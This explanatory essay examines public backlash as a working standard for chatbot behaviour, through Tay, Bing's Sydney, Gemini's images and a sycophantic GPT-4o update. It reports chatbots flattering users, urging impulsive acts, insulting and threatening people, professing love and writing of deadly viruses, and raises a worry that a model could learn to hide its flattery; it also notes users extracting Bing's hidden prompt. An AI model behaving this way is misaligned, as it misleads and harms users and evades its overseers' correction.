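# Public backlash against chatbot behavior as a working standard for AI alignment

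## How public reaction can set the standard for a chatbot

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Bing Chat hold conversations in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. The companies behind these chatbots have to decide how the programs should behave, including how blunt to be with someone who is wrong, what to refuse, and how to answer a user who is trying to start a fight. An AI system's alignment is the degree to which it behaves as it should, by whatever standard one applies.

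Companies write down standards for chatbot behavior and test for them before release. Even so, several times since 2016 a company has changed or withdrawn a chatbot within days or weeks of launch because people objected to what it was doing. An objection counts as a backlash when it is strong enough that the developer has to respond. If backlash determines which behavior is acceptable in practice, it works as a de facto standard, even though nobody adopted it as a rule.

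In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with, flattered or validated users more than the facts or their interests warranted. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had nevertheless done well on offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed questions before any user sees it. It had also done well in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. A few expert testers at OpenAI thought the behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the test results and began the release on April 24. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

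So the model passed its formal checks and lasted four days. Which standard did it fail?

### Rules, tests and recognition

Public reaction can set the standard for a chatbot partly because "standard" here covers written rules, measured tests, and people's ability to recognize bad conduct when they see it.

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which dates back to May 2024 according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company publishes it partly so that outsiders can tell whether strange behavior is "a bug or a feature". The company compares the document to a constitution, which can't foresee every case and needs something like case law to fill it in. A published rule is weak evidence of what a model will do, because OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow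 the text. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then misbehave in a situation that training never covered.

A test can measure how often a model follows the rule. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for the whole Model Spec, using 596 short prompts aimed at 225 clauses. A second model reads each answer alongside the Spec and a short note on what compliance would mean in that case. It scores the answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

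Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations come up. One prompt checks whether a bot told to write a single haiku writes only one, and failing it would lower the score as much as failing a prompt about somebody's health. A test also covers only what its makers thought to include. In April 2025, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The International AI Safety Report 2026, in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that benchmark results alone don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use.

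People can see that a chatbot's reply is wrong without a rule or a test, and often without having been able to say beforehand what would be wrong. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) studies how ordinary users do this with many kinds of software. In one example, a team spent months removing gender and racial bias from a program that captions images. After release, users pointed out that it was labeling mosques and synagogues as "churches". They didn't need a written policy to see the mistake, but the team hadn't thought to look for it. Shen and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to testers' backgrounds, since people don't know where to look for an insult that has never been aimed at them, and partly to situations that no laboratory reproduces.

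### How developers set conduct, and how fast they can change it

The source of a chatbot's bad behavior matters a lot because a developer can change some parts of the chatbot overnight and others only over months.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer filters a huge body of text and trains the model on it. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* mentions filters for quality and for material likely to produce output that breaks its policies. The pre-trained model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, including many that no company would want its chatbot to use with customers. Fine-tuning narrows this range by training the model on examples of good responses written by people or other models.

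The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. OpenAI says its signals are meant to measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. These goals sometimes conflict, so the weight given to each affects how the finished model behaves.

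Other controls are outside the trained model. The system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) calls it the "metaprompt" and explains that Bing sent it to the model along with the user's question, the recent conversation and the top search results. Classifiers, smaller models that sort text into categories, checked what users typed and what Bing generated, and could hold back a reply or steer the user to another topic. Microsoft could also limit the length of conversations.

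Companies can change these outer controls quickly. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on Sunday night, within hours of deciding there was a problem. The full rollback took about 24 hours and was possible only because an earlier, better-behaved version existed. Microsoft capped Bing conversations at five turns on a Friday, counting one question and one reply as a turn. By the next Tuesday it was already raising the cap to six, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported. Retraining is slower. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. Pre-training a new model takes months.

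A public outcry unfolds over days, so a developer that has to respond to one will edit the prompt, limit conversations, switch the chatbot off or restore an old version, even when the fault lies in the training. Microsoft, for example, capped the length of Bing chat sessions. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* explained that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". The cap ended conversations before they got that long, but it didn't make the model any harder to confuse.

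### From a complaint to a change

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, shows most of the pattern that later cases followed. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from the people it talked to and unveiled it on a Wednesday. That same day it posted racist and sexist messages and denied the Holocaust, as Ingram reported in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016). On Thursday the company said it was working on the problem, and it soon shut the bot down. On Friday its head of research, Peter Lee, apologized for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Nobody needed a written rule to object to the tweets. But Tay picked up its conduct from Twitter users, so some of the public helped produce the behavior that others objected to.

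Tay posted in public, but most chatbot conversations are private, and nobody else sees a bad reply unless the user shares it. Shen and colleagues divide the public reaction to a problem into four phases: someone notices it, word spreads, other people form theories and test them, and sometimes the company fixes it. Their fullest example is Twitter's automatic image cropping. In September 2020 a user noticed that Twitter's preview of a picture showed him and cut out his Black colleague. He swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result. Others tried a long image with the politicians Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that the software was just responding to McConnell's red tie, so they swapped the two men's ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter, which had tested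 the feature for bias before launch, said it would rely less on the algorithm and give users more control.

The testing phase is what separates this from a pile of complaints. A single screenshot could be a fake or a fluke, and a fault that strangers can reproduce at home is much harder for a company to wave away. (Chatbots make this a little harder than image cropping does, as the same question can get a different answer each time.)

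Press coverage usually comes next. In February 2023 the programmer Simon Willison collected some of Bing's strangest replies in a blog post. Willison (2023) reports in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* that the post drew over a million unique visitors within about two weeks and led to an appearance on live television. The developer then patches, pauses or rolls back the system and publishes an explanation. These explanations have come to sound alike. Google wrote in 2024 that Gemini's image feature had "missed the mark". In July 2026 Meta used the same words about an Instagram AI feature that it had removed within four days, according to Campaign India's *Meta removes controversial AI feature within days of launch*.

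Many complaints never start a backlash, even when they are right about the fault. In January 2019, the same Twitter algorithm drew a complaint for cropping a news photograph in a way that cut off two women's heads but not the men's. Only a handful of people took it up, and nothing changed. Shen and colleagues consider several reasons for the difference, including the prominence of the Black Lives Matter movement in 2020, but leave the question open. Similarly, a user in India posted hostile replies from an earlier version of Bing's chatbot on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022, as Mollman recounted in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (2023), but hardly anyone noticed until the following February.

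When a public reaction takes off, the first days seem to predict the rest fairly well, at least on Reddit. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compared what users wrote there before and after several model releases. For GPT-5, the shifts in a window of about nine days correlated at 0.78 with those over the study's full period. The correlation was weaker for some other models, where the short window held very few posts (24 from before the release of DeepSeek R1, for instance). A company that acts within a week is therefore probably not responding only to noise, although Reddit users don't represent the general public.

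Companies also invite some of the public's reaction through iterative deployment, in which they release a system in steps and plan to learn from how people use and respond to it. Microsoft (2023) launched the new Bing as a limited preview and said it wanted "critical feedback" to improve its models.

### Three episodes and the rules behind them

Since Tay, three episodes have followed this course on a much larger scale. Bing Chat, which sometimes called itself Sydney, turned hostile or declared its love in long conversations. Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people and refused some ordinary requests. After an update, GPT-4o flattered users.

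| Episode | Release | First wide alarm | Developer's action | Days from release to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | February 7, 2023 (limited preview) | Week of February 13 | Cap on conversation length, February 17 | 10 |
| Gemini's images of people | February 1, 2024 | Week of February 19 | Pause, by February 23 | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-4o update | April 24–25, 2025 | Weekend of April 26–27 | New system prompt, April 27; rollback from April 28 | 3 (prompt), 4 (rollback) |

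The date of Bing's cap comes from OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023), and the date of Gemini's launch from Google's *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update "after a week", but by the company's own dates it took less than a week. Gemini's three weeks were longer than the other two intervals, but most of that time passed before the pictures attracted wide attention, and Google acted within days once they had.

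Microsoft had publicly forbidden the conduct only in the most general terms, through its broad AI principles. Bing's working instructions were in a hidden system prompt. BGR's *Bing's secret AI rules powering its ChatGPT-like chat have been revealed* (2023) described how users extracted those instructions and posted them on Reddit. Microsoft later wrote that long sessions could produce replies "inconsistent with new Bing's intended tone", but users who received such replies in February had no public text on tone to cite.

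Google's case is less clear. The AI Principles it published in 2018 included commitments to accurate information and to avoiding "unfair bias", and *Bard's latest updates* presented the new image feature as consistent with them. But both sides could appeal to the line about bias. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people so that it would work well for users worldwide, and that the tuning had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. A code of conduct for Gemini itself appeared only that July, five months after the pause, when Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) reported it. Even that code doesn't clearly cover the pictures. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* rule out factual errors that could do significant harm to someone's health,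 safety or finances, which a wrongly drawn historical figure is unlikely to do. A critic could at best cite the opening sentence, which states a general aim of avoiding "real-world harm or offense".

Only OpenAI had published a specific rule. OpenAI (2025) issued a version of its Model Spec on April 11, two weeks before the update, with a section titled "Don't be sycophantic". In it, OpenAI tells the model to act as a "firm sounding board" for people's ideas, "rather than a sponge that doles out praise", and gives examples of answers that break the rule. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had violated it. The rule didn't stop the release because no launch test was attached to it, and OpenAI acted on it only after watching users' reactions to the new model for a weekend.

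## Four views of what public reaction is worth

People who trust real use to expose faults see the GPT-4o weekend as a success, because within three days users exposed a problem that had got past every formal check. Others think a company with a written rule against flattery should also test for it, and they see the episode as careless. A third group doubts that you can learn much about how bad the behavior was from the size of the outcry. A fourth thinks hundreds of millions of users shouldn't all get the same behavior.

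These positions overlap, and OpenAI has defended three of them at one time or another. But they lead to quite different advice for a developer whose chatbot is suddenly getting heavy news coverage.

### Real use finds what laboratories miss

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the fullest case for learning from the public, in its argument for iterative deployment. The argument depends on how one expects AI to progress. OpenAI used to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do mental work as well as people can, would arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, a developer can only practice beforehand, by treating today's systems with far more caution than their apparent power calls for. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it initially withheld for fear of misuse.

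OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with the first AGI as one point along the way. If each system resembles the one before it, a company can learn how to make the next one safe by watching what people do with the current one. On this view, OpenAI writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Microsoft made the same argument about a particular fault. In February 2023, after Bing's chatbot declared its love to the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab" (Fortune, 2023). Another Microsoft executive, Yusuf Mehdi, explained in NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) that the company hadn't expected people to hold hours-long conversations that strayed into personal matters. Customers often use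 a product in ways its makers didn't imagine, and those uses are hard to test for in advance.

Abilities can stay hidden in the same way. The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* reported a conference talk by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI research head who co-founded the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI had not expected GPT-3 to speak Italian or write Python code, but discovered both abilities while training it. The company learned only after release, from a user's tweet, that the model could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that you have to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do.

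He also saw a problem with this, because a developer could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it. If the developer relies on release to find out, a million people will already have the model by then.

OpenAI deals with this problem by limiting the argument. After the GPT-4o rollback, it wrote that it tests extensively before launch for the severe risks it already knows about, and that real use helps it spot "more subtle or emerging issues, like changes in tone or style". If a future model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI says it might confine the model to secure settings or trusted users, or release only things the model had made. Public testing is therefore meant for cases where mistakes should do little harm. But faults of tone can be serious. By OpenAI's own account, the April update also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, which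 raised concerns about users' mental health.

It also doesn't follow that the public has to do the testing just because laboratory tests aren't enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) restates the case for iterative deployment on the ground that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". That seems right, but OpenAI was drawing on limited, monitored use inside the company. A developer has many options between a fixed set of prompts and a public release, such as paying people to talk to the chatbot for hours.

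The main argument against trying to anticipate every type of interaction before releasing a chatbot is the time it takes. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, granted to NPR that a company that tried might take so long that a competitor would undercut it. He still thought that Microsoft's launch was "not a responsible way" to release a product to so many people.

### Find the fault before release

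When OpenAI published its statement on iterative deployment, its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the statement subtly tips OpenAI toward releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint is about the burden of proof. Hardly anyone can have such evidence of what a chatbot will do to its users before it is released, so a developer that insists on it will usually get it from people who have already come to harm.

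In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, calls testing "today's most important AI safety process" because a company that catches bad behavior ahead of time can avoid using the model at all. Public alarm comes too late for that, because people are already talking to the model. Adler describes the April version of ChatGPT as encouraging grand delusions and self-harm in some users.

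Adler objected to the update before OpenAI withdrew it, and he based his objection on the company's own Model Spec rather than on how many people were annoyed. He told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that the model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted for it, and he pointed to the spec's section on sycophancy. Anyone with the spec could have checked the model against it in advance. On this view, OpenAI should have done that check itself instead of leaving the public to find the problem after release.

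He also doubted that a correction made under pressure would fix the cause. He said a developer that tells a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". This worry applies especially to public reaction, since people can only object to flattery they notice. If a developer makes repairs mainly in response to complaints, it has much less reason to look for subtle flattery than to remove the obvious kind.

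The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had a related worry about Bing. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), posted the week the chatbot's conduct became news, he wrote that the fine-tuning appeared surprisingly bad. Many of the failures looked new, or worse than anything he had seen from ChatGPT. He raised the hypothesis, which he called scary, that Bing might be running on a larger pre-trained model and that such failures might be harder to remove from larger, more capable models. Research he had contributed to gave some support to the second part of this hypothesis.

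Hubinger's post shows why someone might find public reaction a poor guide, though he wasn't arguing about what that reaction is worth. He treated Bing's insults as evidence about a training method. If his hypothesis was right, the same problem would come back in later models, whatever happened to this one. Most people upset by Bing wanted it to stop insulting them, and a cap on conversation length could largely satisfy them without anyone learning whether he was right.

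Still, he built the post out of other people's screenshots and admitted he couldn't be certain they were all real. Even a researcher looking for deep faults in training needed ordinary users to provoke the chatbot first. Those who argue for testing before release have to explain who would have had those conversations otherwise.

OpenAI's expert testers had sensed that something was off with the GPT-4o update before it launched. OpenAI later called its decision to go ahead "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches on such qualitative signals, even when the A/B tests looked good. A developer could go further and let such testers block a launch until someone finds out what is causing their unease. This would produce some false alarms, because testers who dislike a change in style would sometimes hold up a model that was fine. Adler has written about a "minimum testing period" for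 the most advanced models, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*.

### An outcry measures attention

Both arguments so far assume that when the public objects loudly, something is wrong. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, questioned that assumption when Gemini's pictures went viral. "Are these cherry-picked examples?" she asked in Fast Company Middle East. She didn't think anyone could say with confidence whether the model was biased without analyzing images at scale across many different prompts.

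Her point is about a missing denominator. Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a day and goes badly wrong in one out of every 10,000. That makes 100 awful conversations a day, which is more than enough to fill the newspapers for a week. Now suppose it goes badly wrong in one out of ten. The newspapers might look about the same, because they only have room for the worst few. (These numbers are invented, but Mehdi made the same move in Microsoft's defense when he called Bing's outbursts "literally a handful of examples" against a million tester previews.)

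The Washington Post (2024) had the same difficulty with Gemini and wrote that it was unclear how widespread the problem was. Before Google switched the feature off, one of its reporters made six everyday requests, including ones for a teacher, an engineer and a good-looking man, and got pictures of white people. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Gemini couldn't draw white people at all, but they are weak evidence against the viral examples because none of the requests was for a historical scene.

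The second part of the argument is about power. Some mistakes get attention because of whom they offend. Gizmodo's *Google Tells Anti-Woke Babies That Gemini's Black Vikings Missed The Mark* compared the outrage over Gemini with image generators' long record of doing badly at pictures of people of color. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* described how conservative commentators seized on the errors. If similar errors are ignored in one case but lead to a suspension in another, the reaction reflects the influence of the people offended as well as the fault.

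One can believe this and still think the fault was real. Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote an essay for TIME on how companies could do better and avoid handing the far right "unhelpful ammunition in culture wars". She also wrote that she and her co-lead had warned in a report about exactly the kinds of issues seen in the pictures, before Google fired them both. Mitchell saw the political use of the episode and the company's poor strategy as separate problems, and thought Google could have prevented both by listening to its own experts earlier.

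Critics on the right also talk about power, but they think the company holds it. The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), an opinion column, argues that "woke A.I." is a technical description of Gemini rather than an insult, and it relies on written answers as much as on pictures. One commentator got Gemini to argue for staying child-free but not for having a large family. A pattern like that across unrelated subjects is harder to dismiss as one bad screenshot. Mind Matters (2024), citing a report in The Free Press, quoted a former Google researcher: "The model is just a reflection of the people who trained it". If so, a small group of employees had already set the standard without asking anyone, and the backlash gave outsiders some say in it for the first time.

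People can agree that influence determines what a chatbot does and still disagree about the outcry. Some see it as a loud group pressuring a company, and others as the only check on a company that was pushing its users around. Neither view settles whether the conduct was wrong. Judging that requires a measure that doesn't depend on the outcry, such as the large-scale comparison Chowdhury asked for.

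### Let users choose

Perhaps no single way of behaving is right for every user. Five days after the GPT-4o update went out to everyone, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, in every culture, and that "a single default can't capture every preference". The company promised to make it easier for users to adjust the model's behavior, including by choosing from several default personalities.

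On this view, a person who complains that the chatbot is too cheerful has found a setting that doesn't suit them. The remedy is to let them change it, and nobody has to decide whether the majority is right about how cheerful a chatbot should be.

OpenAI says users should be able to change the default "to the extent that it is safe and feasible", and in its broader statement on alignment it says society should set the outer bounds on AI behavior. In effect there are two standards, a common limit and a personal choice within it. It is hard to decide which standard should apply to a given dispute. Tone seems easy to leave to personal choice. A picture of a historical figure is harder, because the person who asks for it can post it where others will see it.

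Some users have claimed a right to choose their model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and a campaign under the hashtag #Keep4o got GPT-4o restored within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected the campaign's posts. One person wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and called this a basic right that OpenAI had taken away. Others had made fun of the same model in April for its flattery, so no single default could have pleased both groups.

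But flattery is also where letting users choose works worst. Goldman enjoyed it when ChatGPT called her outline "amazing" and "a game-changer", until she started to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher whom Goldman consulted, warned that a sycophantic model can reinforce people's mistaken beliefs about their health or their finances. Someone who picks the agreeable personality because it agrees with them may be worse off for that choice. A/B tests have the same problem. In OpenAI's tests, users preferred the update that the company soon had to withdraw.

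Users can also choose only among the personalities the developer offers, and the developer can withdraw one they like, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists had a version of this argument about the US Congress forty years ago. Congress writes laws and leaves government agencies to carry them out, and many scholars thought it neglected to check what the agencies did. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz replied in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that these scholars were looking for the wrong kind of checking.

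McCubbins and Schwartz described two kinds of congressional oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by examining a sample of an agency's work through hearings, reports and field visits. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and it responds to the complaints. In these terms, a chatbot developer's offline evaluations are police patrols and a public backlash is a fire alarm.

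McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reasons to prefer alarms. A patrol spends much of its time inspecting things that are fine, and because it checks only a sample, it can miss violations that hurt people badly. With an alarm, the people who are hurt look for violations and bear much of the cost. Complaints also help settle what a law means. Congress often states its goals so vaguely that nobody can tell whether an agency has violated them until somebody objects to a particular decision. OpenAI has similarly remarked that its Model Spec needs something like case law, and people can likewise recognize bad conduct in a chatbot without having had a rule against it.

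The two authors conceded that fire alarms tend to favor particular people and groups over the public at large. In their view, whether this was a defect depended on one's politics.

Public complaints can work as oversight only if the people affected notice the problem. Someone whom a chatbot insults knows it at once, but someone whom it flatters may be the last to know, so a lack of complaints about flattery isn't evidence that all is well. Complaints also have to reach someone who can act on them. Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted about Sydney on a forum, the only channel he had, and nothing came of it. Mollman reports that an outside researcher who later found the exchange said Microsoft's own service representative had no idea what was going on.

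For public backlash to work as oversight, complaints from people without a following must be as effective as anyone else's, or some users will be left unprotected. The harm done before someone responds must also be tolerable. Backlash is therefore much better suited to a fault that annoys a thousand people than to one that does irreversible harm to ten.

Congress built its alarms deliberately, with legal rights to information and to a hearing, and a citizen with a complaint against an agency can take it to a court or a legislator. Chatbot users mostly lack such a system. They usually complain to the company that made the chatbot, which then decides whether its own product has a problem and is also responsible for fixing it. Bad publicity gives the company a reason to act, but that reason is strongest for the faults that embarrass it most, which aren't necessarily the most harmful.

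### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways that companies and other organizations find out they are getting worse. Customers can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). A company can see from departures how many people are unhappy, but often not why. Complaints can explain the reasons, but the company has to guess how many others feel the same.

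Exit works as a warning only if some customers are alert and others are slow to move. If nobody leaves, the company gets no warning, and if everyone leaves at once, it fails before it can fix anything. Customers also need a better alternative. Hirschman pointed out that when rival firms share a defect, unhappy customers may switch between them, so that each firm gains about as many customers as it loses and none is under pressure to improve. Goldman's experts described sycophancy as an industry-wide problem, which would make it a defect of this kind, and a user who leaves one flattering chatbot for another would give neither company much information.

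Voice takes effort, so people use it when they think it might succeed and when leaving is difficult or painful. Loyalty keeps people around long enough to argue, but they use voice less when exit is easy. Hirschman's example was a public school in decline. The parents who care most about quality are often the first to move their children elsewhere, so the school loses the people who would have fought hardest to improve it.

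Lai uses this distinction to explain why members of the GPT-4o campaign made demands on OpenAI rather than advising people where to move. Many depended on ChatGPT for work or study. Others believed their companion existed only in that model. One of them wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." No rival could offer them that companion, so their only option was to pressure OpenAI.

Hirschman's theory also applies to selectable personalities, which are a kind of exit inside the product. A user who can't stand the default can switch in a few seconds without leaving ChatGPT. That is good for the user, but it could make public reaction a less reliable warning. If the people who notice flattery most readily all switch to a blunter setting, they stop complaining about the default, and most of those who still use it didn't mind the flattery or didn't notice it. A developer could partly make up for this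 by tracking who switches and asking them why.

### What the episodes can settle

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a company should protect people from advice they enjoy. Much of it is about facts, and the record of the three episodes is relevant to six questions.

1. **Did public alarm find Bing's fault in time?** Scott's claim is in trouble if longer test sessions at Microsoft would have brought out the same hostility, or if earlier users had already reported it to people who could have acted.

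2. **Did the public see something in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI's tests had missed?** It matters whether users discovered the flattery or only forced the company to take its own testers seriously.

3. **Which harms does the public not protest?** If people tend to like the conduct that harms them, as experiments on sycophancy can check, then silence is weak evidence of good behavior. Letting users choose would be a weak safeguard too.

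4. **Whose objections to Gemini's images counted?** Chowdhury's doubt and the complaint about unequal influence both turn on how common the errors were, and on what happened when other groups objected to similar ones.

5. **Who takes part in a backlash, and do they agree?** A developer can follow public opinion only if there is one. If the loudest users want opposite things, the case for choice gets stronger, and so does the suspicion that companies are responding to whoever happens to be posting that week.

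6. **Do the repairs outlast the outcry?** Adler's fear that a model might learn to flatter less obviously is something that people can test, provided that somebody is still testing after the newspapers have moved on.

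## Bing's Sydney: did public alarm find the fault in time?

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited preview on February 7, 2023. Users had to join a waitlist, and within a week the company had testers in more than 169 countries. Kevin Roose of the New York Times at first wrote that it had replaced Google as his favorite search engine.

Hostile replies began to circulate within days. In a Reddit post quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*, Bing insisted that the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* hadn't come out yet because the year was still 2022. When the user said it was 2023, Bing blamed the user's phone. "You have not been a good user," it wrote. "I have been a good chatbot." Pringle (2023) reported such complaints by February 14 in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*. Bing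 was also hostile to journalists, comparing Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to NPR.

Roose talked to Bing for two hours on the evening of February 14. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) describes bringing up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that people hide, and asking Bing to describe its own with as little filtering as possible. Bing wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. When he pressed it about extreme acts, it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and obtaining nuclear access codes, and a safety filter apparently deleted the message at once.

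After about an hour, Bing told Roose that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. When he replied that he was happily married and had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner with his wife, Bing told him the dinner had been boring. He tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. Bing gave him sensible advice with links, then declared its love again.

Roose interviewed Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, the next day, and Scott said the company might experiment with limiting the length of conversations. Microsoft also published a review of Bing's first week that Wednesday, which acknowledged trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions. Roose's column came out on Thursday, February 16. On Friday, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day. The company was therefore already thinking about long conversations before the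 column appeared, though the column may have sped up its response.

### How 71% of ratings could be good

In the same first-week review, Microsoft reported that 71% of testers' feedback on Bing's answers was a thumbs-up. It added that the unintended tone took "a lot of prompting" to produce, so most users wouldn't run into it. Both the score and that week's alarming news stories could easily be true.

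A thumbs-up rates a single answer, and most answers came from short conversations. Microsoft told Prakash that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages (*Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, 2023). When it announced the caps on conversation length, Microsoft said about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Suppose the longest 1% of conversations averaged 25 answers each and the rest averaged three. (These averages are invented, though 50 messages do contain about 25 answers.) The long conversations would then supply about 8% of all answers. Even if testers had given all of those a thumbs-down, the overall score could still have been as high as 92%. A score of 71% is therefore very weak evidence of what happens in a two-hour conversation.

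People who talked to Sydney also might not have given it a thumbs-down, because a reply can be entertaining even if no search engine should give it. Roose reports that the newsletter writer Ben Thompson called his encounter "the most surprising and mind-blowing computer experience of my life". In the chat's first week, Microsoft noticed that people were using it for "social entertainment", which the company hadn't fully envisioned.

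Microsoft's remark about prompting is only partly right. Roose admitted that he had pushed Bing out of its comfort zone, and asking a chatbot for its darkest wishes is likely to produce some. But he hadn't asked it to say it loved him, and he couldn't get it to stop. The *Avatar* user did even less to provoke Bing, only correcting it about the date.

### The complaint from India

On November 23, 2022, almost eleven weeks before the preview, a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted a thread on Microsoft's support forum titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". By his account, the chatbot became rude after he compared it to a robot named Sofia. When he warned it that he might report it, it replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes another reply, in which the chatbot rejected all feedback and said, "I am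 perfect and superior."

The chatbot's reply was a fairly accurate forecast of what Microsoft would do with the complaint. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that a service representative answered, "I'm not quite sure I understand your post," and asked whether it concerned Bing. Another user wrote that the company should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The thread had been public for 89 days, and Sydney was already famous, when Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to it on February 20.

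Mollman could not independently confirm that the replies Gupta posted were authentic, but they closely resemble what testers saw in February. A hoaxer would have had to imitate that style months before most people had heard of it. Microsoft also confirmed that Sydney was the code name of a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote after the uproar that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. But The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive or disturbing replies dating back to November. These accounts are hard to reconcile. Perhaps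 some engineers were working on the tone of replies without knowing about the forum, or Parakhin didn't know what they were working on. If Microsoft did know about the problem, it failed to fix it, and it learned even less from the public alarm in February.

Either way, the complaint weakens Scott's claim that such conduct would be "impossible to discover in the lab". It doesn't strictly refute him, because Gupta was an ordinary user of a live product and no lab had found the fault. But a trial with far less publicity had already exposed it, and Gupta had described it, with quotations, on Microsoft's own forum. If someone with the power to act had read the post, Microsoft could have learned that its chatbot could turn hostile to users without needing a worldwide preview.

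The public alarm in February mainly made the problem impossible for senior people to overlook. It also brought many more examples, which helped show that the problem wasn't confined to one irritable user.

Microsoft's forum covered many products, so one angry thread could easily have seemed unimportant. Matsakis thinks executives "can be forgiven" for failing to read a few forum posts, but she thinks Microsoft should have known from Tay's failure in 2016 that chatbots tend to misbehave when users provoke them.

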